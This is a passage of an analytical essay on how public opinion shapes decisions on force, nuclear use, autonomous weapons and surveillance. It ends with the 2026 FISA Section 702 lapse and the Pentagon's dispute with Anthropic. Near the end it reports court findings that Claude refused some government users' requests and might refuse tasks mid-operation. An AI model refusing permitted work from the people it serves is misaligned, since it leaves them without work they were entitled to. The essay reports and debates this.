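Asking politicians whether they follow public opinion doesn't reveal much, because few want to admit either to ignoring voters or to obeying them. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) tested indirectly whether politicians follow it, using current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

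The legislators read a story in which ten armed terrorists had come through a tunnel near the Lebanese border, planning to take hostages. Some escaped back into Lebanon, and the government was considering an attack on their bases. The story had two versions, which differed only in how the public reacted. Half the legislators read that more than 75 per cent of voters wanted the attack and that citizens were demonstrating for it, while the other half read that more than 75 per cent opposed it and that citizens were demonstrating to stop it.

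Legislators were more willing to attack when the public favoured it. In answer to separate questions, they said they expected serious political damage from going to war against the public's wishes or refusing a war the public wanted. This evidence is unusually direct, because most research on the subject has to infer what politicians would have done.

According to the article's *Supplementary Information*, the researchers found contact details for 288 people and 87 answered. With only about 43 people in each group, the experiment could detect only a large effect, because a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. Left-wing parties were over-represented, and religious and Arab parties were under-represented. Random assignment should keep this from biasing the comparison between the groups, but the effect might differ in a parliament with another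 mix of parties.

About three-quarters of the respondents were former members, who no longer had a seat to lose. They may have answered as they would have in office, or they may have thought that a democracy should not fight without public support, which is a different restraint from fear of losing votes.

The story also gave public opinion a good chance to matter by describing a divided security establishment. In David Meyer's account of nuclear politics, outsiders can have influence when there is such a division. Legislators facing a united military might pay less attention to the demonstrators. Every participant also read about a public that was either strongly for or strongly against the attack, so the experiment cannot show whether opposition discouraged legislators or support encouraged them.

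Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo also asked whether voters choose leaders by their security policies. Israelis in 2016 and Americans in 2017 compared pairs of imaginary parties or candidates whose positions and personal characteristics the researchers set at random. Averaging over many comparisons shows how much each feature raises or lowers support. Security policy mattered about as much as economic and religious policy, and far more than gender, race or experience. But each table gave security the same space as the economy, while in a real campaign most voters hear far more about prices than about weapons. The experiment also offered a choice between hawks and doves in general, so the results are weak evidence of whether anyone would change their vote over a single programme.

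Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, ran a similar test of views on nuclear weapon use among British members of parliament and government employees in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an Iranian chemical attack, a North Korean nuclear strike and a nuclear conflict between India and Pakistan, with different levels of public support for using nuclear weapons. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025), participants in the Iranian case who read that the public favoured a nuclear strike were significantly more likely to endorse one, and also more likely to think their country would carry it out. In the North Korean case, where the enemy had already used a nuclear weapon, public opinion had a significant effect only on the British officials.

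Government employees do not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and an official filling in a questionnaire is not under the pressure of a real crisis. Still, the researchers describe public opinion as a force that can both enable and constrain, and the Iranian result is a clear example of it enabling. Protest movements depend on officials who pay attention to the public, but those same officials may become more willing to use a terrible weapon if the public wants it.

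### How many Americans would approve of a nuclear strike

Presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Richard Nixon believed that using nuclear weapons would cause an uproar. Scholars who agree often speak of a "nuclear taboo", a prohibition so strong that people do not even consider breaking it. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether ordinary Americans hold this taboo. In one version, people read a news story about a US nuclear strike that had destroyed an al-Qaeda atomic bomb laboratory in Syria and killed 1,000 civilians. The researchers found that people had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and decided mostly by how useful the weapon would be.

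Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested a scenario modelled on the decision Harry Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015 they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked a US warship and started a war that had already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president could march on Tehran, which would probably kill 20,000 more Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. Bombing the city is much harder to defend than accidentally killing a thousand people while destroying a terrorist bomb factory.

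The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 55.6 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to continuing the invasion, and 47.7 per cent preferred a strike that would kill two million. In both cases, just over 59 per cent said they would support the president's decision to order the strike even if they would have chosen differently.

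The last answer matters most for a president. In the two-million case, support for the decision was about 11 points higher than preference for the strike, so a noticeable share of the public would have supported a strike they did not prefer. Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons during a war, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

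Fewer people preferred the strike, though, when they were also offered a diplomatic deal. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, describes a version in which Iran's supreme leader would lose political power but stay on as a spiritual figure and escape prosecution. The share preferring the strike that killed 100,000 people fell to 40.3 per cent, and 41.1 per cent chose the deal. Much of the apparent enthusiasm for the strike had therefore depended on the lack of another way to end the war. Preble draws the darker but compatible conclusion that two in five would rather kill 100,000 people than make a fairly small concession.

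Researchers have repeated these experiments many times. Schwartz (2024) reports that the pattern largely held in France, Israel and the United Kingdom. His own four experiments, with more than 3,000 people in the United States and India, varied which country carried out the strike. In one, Americans read about an attack on an Islamic State laboratory by their own country, France, Russia or Pakistan. Support was lower when the attacker was a foreign country that was neither an ally nor a partner, but people judged an ally's strike no more harshly than their own country's. This contradicted Schwartz's prediction, made before he saw the data, that they would judge allies more harshly.

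He takes this as evidence against officials' fear that their country would lose its allies if it used nuclear weapons. That conclusion goes further than his samples allow, because he surveyed no Europeans. The 1950 American policy paper he quotes expresses concern about Western Europe in particular, where millions later marched against American missiles.

Support for using nuclear weapons is lower against an enemy that can retaliate. Schwartz cites Lauren Sukin's finding that majorities of Americans and South Koreans opposed using them first against Russia or North Korea. He also cites Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, who found that Russians disapproved of a nuclear attack on NATO forces more than of a conventional one. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* describes a later survey by the same pair, in which Russian opinion had stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine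 despite the government's nuclear threats.

Critics make a strong case that the experiments are unrealistic. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and leave out the political stakes. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that no generals or experts in the Iranian story spoke against the strike, although in reality some surely would. It also notes that support for nuclear weapons remains low when pollsters ask about them in the abstract. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) discusses the same gap between polls and experiments in connection with a survey of Italians. A general question lets people express a principle without giving anything up for it, while the experiments make them choose between foreign civilians and their own soldiers.

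Neither method reproduces a backlash. The movements against nuclear tests and the Euromissiles grew over months or years, whereas a survey experiment measures how each person reacts, alone at a screen, a few minutes after learning of the problem. That is a reasonable guide to public opinion in the first days of a war, but a poor one to how people would feel about a weapons programme after the long public argument that its opponents usually have time for.

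A real war with Iran has since supplied some of the missing context. The Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) reports that Americans disapproved of the Trump administration's handling of the war, were reluctant to risk ground troops and were troubled by actions that would kill more Iranian civilians. The last finding seems to conflict with the 2015 results, but Iran struck first in Sagan and Valentino's scenario, whereas Americans in 2026 blamed the United States as much as Iran. Preble had suggested in 2017 that the public might be less willing to support massive force if the United States started the war. Party loyalty remained strong, with 73 per cent of Republicans approving of the president's conduct of the war.

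Publishing these experiments could also weaken the restraint they test. Bundy and Nixon may have overestimated how angry Americans would be about a nuclear strike, and if so, their mistake made the world safer. A leader who reads that 59 per cent would approve has one less reason to hesitate, and the work of Smetana and colleagues suggests that such information influences officials. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on variations of the Iranian scenario run since 2019, adds that nobody should count on leaders to calculate in a standard, predictable way during a deep crisis.

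### When a rival builds the weapon first

Building a weapon in peacetime is a different decision from using one in a war, and public support for building one depends heavily on what other countries are doing. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied this for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Campaigners for a ban had cited polls in which most Americans opposed such weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz objected that the pollsters had asked about the weapons in isolation.

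Horowitz ran two survey experiments that gave respondents some context. Americans became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when that would protect US troops. The weapons were hypothetical to nearly all respondents, so their opinions were probably not firmly held. Horowitz advised modesty in claims about what the public thinks of unfamiliar technology, and that applies to his own results as much as to the campaigners' polls.

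Gallup's 2025 survey found the same pattern after several years of growing familiarity with AI. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 48 per cent of Americans opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. If other nations developed such weapons first, 53 per cent would support US development and 32 per cent would oppose it. The difference in support is about one American in seven.

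Gallup did the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in AI and so has an interest in the second result. The question was also hypothetical, and people who support a weapon in principle may still object to its cost or how it works. But the direction of the shift matches Horowitz's experiments from nearly a decade earlier, and a shift of this size is unlikely to come from wording alone.

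So the public can permit a weapons programme as well as restrain it, and the same people may do both. Under the earlier rule, an official's warning that a rival has started one raises B and lowers L. Many Americans are ready to believe such a warning. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43 per cent thought it very likely.

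The executive also controls most of the evidence about whether a rival has "developed" a weapon. Intelligence agencies make that judgement, usually in secret reports, and it depends on whether a laboratory prototype counts. Lyndon Johnson feared accusations of an "ABM gap" in 1967, but a government that wants to build a weapon has a reason to find a gap and announce it.

Conditional support of this kind can also lead two countries into a race that neither public wanted. Suppose the public in each of two rival democracies opposes building a weapon but would support it if the other side had begun. Neither government has public backing to start if each public believes the other side is holding back, but both have it if each believes the other has begun, even if both are wrong. Because the outcome depends on these beliefs while preferences stay the same, a way to verify what the rival is doing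 can do more for restraint than further persuasion at home. Conditional support also helps to explain the appeal of a mutual nuclear freeze.

Fear of rivals can also reduce support for using nuclear weapons. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 study in which Sagan and Valentino gave Americans arguments for and against a nuclear strike at the same time, as people would hear them in a real debate. Most arguments had little effect once people had also heard the reply. The most effective was a warning that if the United States used nuclear weapons, other countries would be more likely to use them later against America or its allies. It reduced support even when people read counter-arguments, and had a much larger effect than moral and legal objections.

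The study was about the use of nuclear weapons, and the argument may not work as well against building a new weapon. An American nuclear strike would clearly break a precedent that has lasted since 1945, whereas a rival may already be developing autonomous weapons or may convincingly deny doing so. Campaigners would still probably do better to argue that a programme will provoke rivals into building the same thing than to argue only that it is wrong. The argument about provoking rivals becomes much harder to make once most people believe a rival has already started.

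## The lapse of a US surveillance power in 2026

On 12 June 2026 a surveillance power used by American intelligence agencies expired because Congress had not renewed it. Officials had used it more each year and fought to keep it, whereas they had seen little value in the germ weapons and bulk phone records that earlier presidents gave up. Nearly six months later the surveillance was still running, and senior members of both parties were trying to revive the law that had authorised it.

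### From a foreign target to an American's email

The power is Section 702, the 2008 addition to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) that legalised much of George W. Bush's warrantless interception. It lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The original 1978 Act generally requires a judge to approve each target. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a yearly "certification" that describes the kinds of intelligence they want and sets rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching the results. Once a judge approves the rules, analysts choose the targets themselves.

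A target must be a foreigner who is probably outside the United States and is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence, but need not be suspected of wrongdoing. Analysts enter the target's phone number or email address, and the company supplies the messages. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, 30 per cent more than two years earlier. Individual court orders covered only about 606 targets.

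The government is not allowed to target Americans in this way, but it receives their side of any exchange with a target. An American who emails a foreign business partner may have the whole correspondence stored in a government database, even if neither of them has done anything wrong.

Congress has argued mostly about what the government does with those messages after collecting them. The FBI receives data on about 3 per cent of the targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations. Its agents can search the data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant, though they would need a judge's order to intercept that person's messages directly. Critics call these warrantless searches "backdoor searches". Defenders reply that a search collects nothing new, because the government already holds the messages lawfully.

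Judges also disagree about this. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court in 2019 and a district judge in the same case in December 2024 both lent support to the argument that such searches need a warrant or a recognised exception. The surveillance court has rejected that argument.

### A tied vote in 2024

The FBI's conduct had given the critics a strong case. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, agents had improperly searched for messages of protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress. Many Republicans also objected to the FBI's applications to wiretap an adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. An inspector general had found "significant inaccuracies" in those applications, although the FBI had made them under a different part of the Act.

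In April 2024 a cross-party coalition in the House proposed requiring a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. The amendment failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212, Del Valle reported in *House votes to reauthorize FISA, without the warrant requirement amendment*. The Senate then passed the renewal by 60 votes to 34, a few minutes before the power was due to expire, according to California Insider's *Congress grapples with spy law renewal as deadline looms*.

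The new law required an FBI supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American beforehand, and the Justice Department to audit it afterwards. It banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, but it also widened the power by letting agencies collect intelligence on the international drug trade. The coalition's most useful gain was probably the sunset clause, which gave it another chance after only two years.

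### How the renewal failed

Trump had once called on Congress to "KILL FISA", but in 2026 his administration asked for an 18-month extension with no changes. Republican critics in the House helped to defeat that proposal and a five-year alternative. The alternative had a section labelled a warrant requirement, but Roll Call reported that critics thought it changed nothing. The House later passed a three-year renewal without a warrant rule, but the Senate declined to take it up. Congress postponed the April deadline twice. The House approved the second postponement, until 12 June, by 261 votes to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026).

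Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal ally who ran a federal housing agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a longstanding supporter of Section 702, warned that Pulte could in theory search for information on Americans. He compared the appointment to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said his party would not resume negotiations until Trump reversed the appointment.

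On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218 (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Nineteen Republicans voted against it and only seven Democrats for it. Hours later Trump announced he would nominate a federal prosecutor, Jay Clayton, as permanent director, but Congress had already left for recess.

The demand for a warrant had blocked a long renewal since the spring, and without that demand there would have been no June deadline. But it had not stopped the House from approving a short extension six weeks earlier. The main change since then was Pulte's appointment, which best explains why so many Democrats now refused to support the bill. The 19 Republican rebels still mattered, because the bill would have passed by 217 to 199 if they had all supported it.

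Trump also tried to tie renewal to a voting bill. This may have hardened Democratic opposition, but it cannot directly explain the result on 11 June, because the extension before the House left the surveillance law unchanged and contained no new voting rules.

Democrats had other reasons for distrust besides Pulte's appointment. Himes had predicted in November 2025 that his party would be less willing to renew the power, according to The Record's *Democratic support for surveillance powers will be 'heavier lift' next time* (2025). Silverio's *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that three prominent Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said in July that they would still oppose renewal with Clayton in charge.

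The episode fits Posner and Vermeule's theory fairly well. Many Democrats thought the surveillance was useful but did not trust the person the president had chosen to run it. Their objection did not depend on any new leak or scandal about Section 702. The Republican rebels had a different complaint, but the two groups could block renewal by withholding their votes on the same day, without agreeing on a reform.

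### Why the surveillance continued

Surveillance under the 2008 law continued after the lapse because a transition clause keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in force until it expires. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group that favours a warrant rule, calculates that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027.

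Some members of Congress doubted that companies would keep cooperating. Two providers had privately warned in 2024 that they would stop if the law expired, even though the court had renewed the certification that year. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, feared companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. Himes said nobody had tested in court whether a certification was enough without the statute.

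The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) suggests that the government's position is stronger than feared. The transition clause expressly preserves the companies' legal protection for as long as a directive lasts. A company can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, but the court can order it to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. The court faced a very similar question in 2008, after a temporary predecessor of Section 702 had expired, and held that directives issued under the old law remained valid and that it could still enforce them. A higher panel upheld the decision but did not discuss whether the lower court had kept its authority.

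The lapse would mainly take effect when the certification expires, because the government would then generally have to return to the 1978 procedure and get a separate order for each target. Agencies could hardly do this for 350,000 people, many of whom would be ineligible because they would not count as agents of a foreign power. The transition clause postponed that problem by about nine months, which made the lapse less dangerous for the agencies but also made it easier for legislators to let the deadline pass.

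On 6 June two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify the targets they might lose and find other ways to watch them. They also suggested drafting an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would move the legal basis for the surveillance from a statute to the president's own claimed powers. A company asked to cooperate on that basis would have more reason to refuse, because Section 702 protects companies only when they comply with directives issued under it.

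### What reduced the FBI's searches

The official count of FBI searches for Americans fell by 94 per cent in three years. U.S. Intelligence Community's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives these figures:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

In each of the four years, the FBI counted a search term only once, however often agents used it. It used another method for older figures, such as the "up to 3.4 million" searches in 2021, so comparing those with the newer figures exaggerates the fall.

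More than half of the drop in the number of searches since 2022 came before Congress passed the 2024 law. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) traces the earlier reforms to the surveillance court and the Justice Department. The court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's practices violated both Section 702 and the Constitution. When violations continued, the bureau changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, rather than opt out. In 2023 the FBI introduced penalties for employees who repeatedly broke the rules.

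The 2024 law probably explains much of the next fall, of about 90 per cent in a single year. After it passed, the FBI went further than Congress required by letting only its lawyers approve searches for Americans. The inspector general found that the widespread violations of earlier years appeared to have stopped, but warned that one year of data was too little to tell whether the improvement would last.

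Some of the decline may have come from fear and inconvenience. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which staff wrote when the board had too few members to vote, lists paperwork, "audit fatigue" and worry about punishment among the possible reasons. FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that agents might not be making searches they should. The figures cannot show which searches disappeared, though a critic might call the agents' caution the intended result. But searches connected with political, media and religious groups or their prominent members rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

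The count of searches is also incomplete. Agents had been using a filter that listed everyone in contact with a foreign target and let them pick a person and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it kept no proper record. Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024, and the FBI disabled it in early 2025. The Brennan Center cites press reports that the court's classified ruling of March 2026 found similar tools in use at the FBI, the CIA and the NSA.

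No one can therefore say exactly how far the searches have fallen. A large real decline still seems likely, because officials who wanted more searches also complained about it, and they had no incentive to exaggerate how restrictive the reforms were. The political pressure reduced the use of Americans' data, but collection from foreigners grew throughout the period.

### The argument over a warrant

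The agencies argue that no other source could easily replace Section 702. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *FISA 702 Headlines* (2026), 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's main intelligence summary, used information from it in 2025, as did 24 per cent of the NSA's reports. The agencies also credit it with helping to free American hostages and disrupt drug trafficking. The percentages show how widely officials use the information but not how often it was essential, since an article presumably counts even if Section 702 supplied only one detail.

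The oversight board's staff concluded that the programme made the country safer. This was much more favourable than the board's 2014 verdict on the phone-records programme, and it makes abolition harder to defend. Most of the pressure in Congress has been for a warrant rule instead.

Officials say a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. Early in an investigation, an agent may have a reason to search but not enough evidence to satisfy a judge. Sometimes the American is a victim, perhaps of a foreign cyber attack, and there is no probable cause to suspect them of a crime. In 2025 the FBI made 786 searches mainly to protect the person concerned, while more than half of all its searches involved people under investigation.

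Supporters of a warrant answer that the bills allow exceptions for legitimate security needs. Most would also let agents check, before applying to a judge, whether an American had been in contact with a target. Just Security, using government statistics, estimates that this step would remove between 62 and 98 per cent of applications. If searches stayed at the level reported for 2025, judges would receive roughly 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The objection that warrants would overwhelm the courts is therefore much weaker than it was, because of the same reforms that opponents cite as a reason not to require a warrant.

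Those reforms have also divided the coalition. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, voted for the warrant rule in 2024 and against the final law. In 2026 he said that its 56 reforms had "made a huge difference", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Civil liberties groups reply that the Constitution requires a judge's approval however many searches the FBI makes, and that the unrecorded filter searches show why the bureau should not supervise itself. On the eve of the lapse, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) repeated its call for a warrant requirement. Its case is strongest on the filter searches, because internal approvals and audits could not catch searches that the FBI had not classified as searches.

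A warrant rule for Section 702 would not stop government agencies from buying personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and resell details about people. Because brokers sell the data willingly, agencies do not need a court order to get it. Civil liberties groups want Congress to close this "data broker loophole" in the same legislation. Otherwise, agencies that lose easy access to one database could buy some of the same kinds of information elsewhere. Purchased records would not usually replace the contents of private messages, but they can reveal a good deal about a person, and agencies can buy them even when no foreigner is involved.

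### The defence bill

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses from January, which made supporters of Section 702 hurry. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republican leaders to renew the power in the "lame-duck" session, the weeks before the new members arrive. He predicted that Congress would pass "a very different 702" if it waited until 2027, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, also wanted to act before then.

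Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The plan would take away much of the advantage the sunset clause had given opponents, because they might have to vote down the whole defence bill to stop the renewal. Presidents had faced a similar choice over the bills that limited nuclear testing and Total Information Awareness.

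More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose the plan. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) reports that they wanted renewal kept out of all must-pass bills. Ron Wyden, still the leading Senate critic of the surveillance, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to restore the power, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad.

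As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reported no later decision. If the renewal does not pass in the lame-duck session, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certification expires. The agencies would then need a new law much more urgently than they did in June, and supporters of a warrant would have more votes to set its terms.

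## Autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon can develop autonomous weapons under its ordinary annual budget, so their opponents, unlike those of Section 702, have no expiring law to target. They have campaigned for a treaty and protested inside technology companies. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for such weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

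### A treaty without the major powers

The campaign for a treaty followed the example of the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In the mid-1990s, United Nations talks on mines worked by consensus, so a single government could block a ban. Canada started separate negotiations and invited any country willing to give up mines completely. A coalition of aid agencies, medical charities and mine survivors lobbied governments and kept the injuries in the news. More than 120 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, without the United States, Russia or China.

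The absence of those three countries mattered little to most members, which did not expect to fight them. Russia's absence became a serious concern for its neighbours after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw from the treaty, arguing that they might need mines to slow a Russian attack and that Russia had never accepted the ban. Mines were as dangerous to civilians as before, but the five governments now saw a larger benefit in having them (B in the earlier rule), and their voters also feared Russia.

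Several of the landmine campaigners later helped found Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013. Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026) describes it as an international coalition that wants "meaningful human control over the use of force". The campaign copied the landmine movement by making a simple demand and emphasising civilians. It also met the same obstacle, since UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus too.

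Autonomous weapons are harder for a public campaign to restrain than landmines were. Landmines had injured people in dozens of countries before the campaign against them began, and many generals thought they could manage without them, whereas armies expect to need autonomous weapons more each year. Limits on autonomous weapons are also harder to verify, because an inspector can count the mines in a warehouse but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for human approval. Public support for restraint also depends on what other countries do. Gallup found in 2025 that most Americans would back developing such weapons if other countries did so first.

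### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. They told the chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war, and a few resigned. Google announced that it would not renew its contract, and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

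The employees had an advantage that voters lack, because AI specialists were scarce and Google needed them. Maven also earned the company very little. But the Pentagon had the footage and the money, and still wanted to automate the work. Other contractors took it on, most prominently Palantir, and Maven grew into a system that American forces use to find targets. The protest changed Google's behaviour for about seven years, until the company dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance in 2025.

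### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, willingly supplied the military. The most detailed account of its dispute with the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its public ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the military asked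 Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking a request.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have breached a general policy, and other suppliers might have asked for one too.

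Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each refusal. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection might disappear as the models improved. He objected to surveillance on legal grounds, writing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Human analysts can study only a small part of what agencies buy from data brokers, but a model could combine millions of such records into files on individuals. Critics of the National Data Center had feared something similar in 1966, when linking the records was much harder.

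The Pentagon's strongest argument was that Anthropic, which nobody elected, should not decide how the military uses AI. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and voters can remove a president who abuses the power that remains. Officials also worried about relying on a supplier that might object during a war, when a commander under attack could hardly wait for permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

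According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in the short term. Officials could still reasonably refuse to sign away a lawful option they might want later. Anthropic also had reason not to rely on the Pentagon's stated intentions, since a new secretary might not share them.

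Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile labelling Anthropic a risk with treating Claude as an essential supply.

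Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "radical left, woke company". The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase out the technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

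Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported safeguards as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a large customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about the safeguards. The deal shows how quickly the Pentagon could find another supplier, as it had after Google left Maven.

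### Two labels and two rulings

Hegseth applied the label under two separate laws, and different courts heard the challenges.

| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the label | 8 April: leaves the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by 2 to 1 |

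Congress wrote the older law because it feared that foreign suppliers could give enemies a way into military computers. The law defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Before using the law, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He argued that the company had become a greater risk when it insisted on limits beyond what the law required and criticised the Pentagon in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the label was applied,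 Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Lin found that the memo's technical claims did not hold up. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and any new version had to pass the military's own tests before use. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

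Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Some of the best evidence was an email about the contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, two days after he had described an unacceptable threat. He wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, so her ruling did not force it to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

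The appeals court took a different view of the risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority focused on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. This risk exists even if Anthropic cannot access military computers, because the model could refuse a task by itself. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

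The worry about refusals is legitimate, but it is a better reason to test a model carefully than to single out Anthropic. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. In the one refusal case Lin discusses, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The two limits in the contract were a separate matter. They restricted what the military could do with Claude, and no one had programmed them into the model as a switch.

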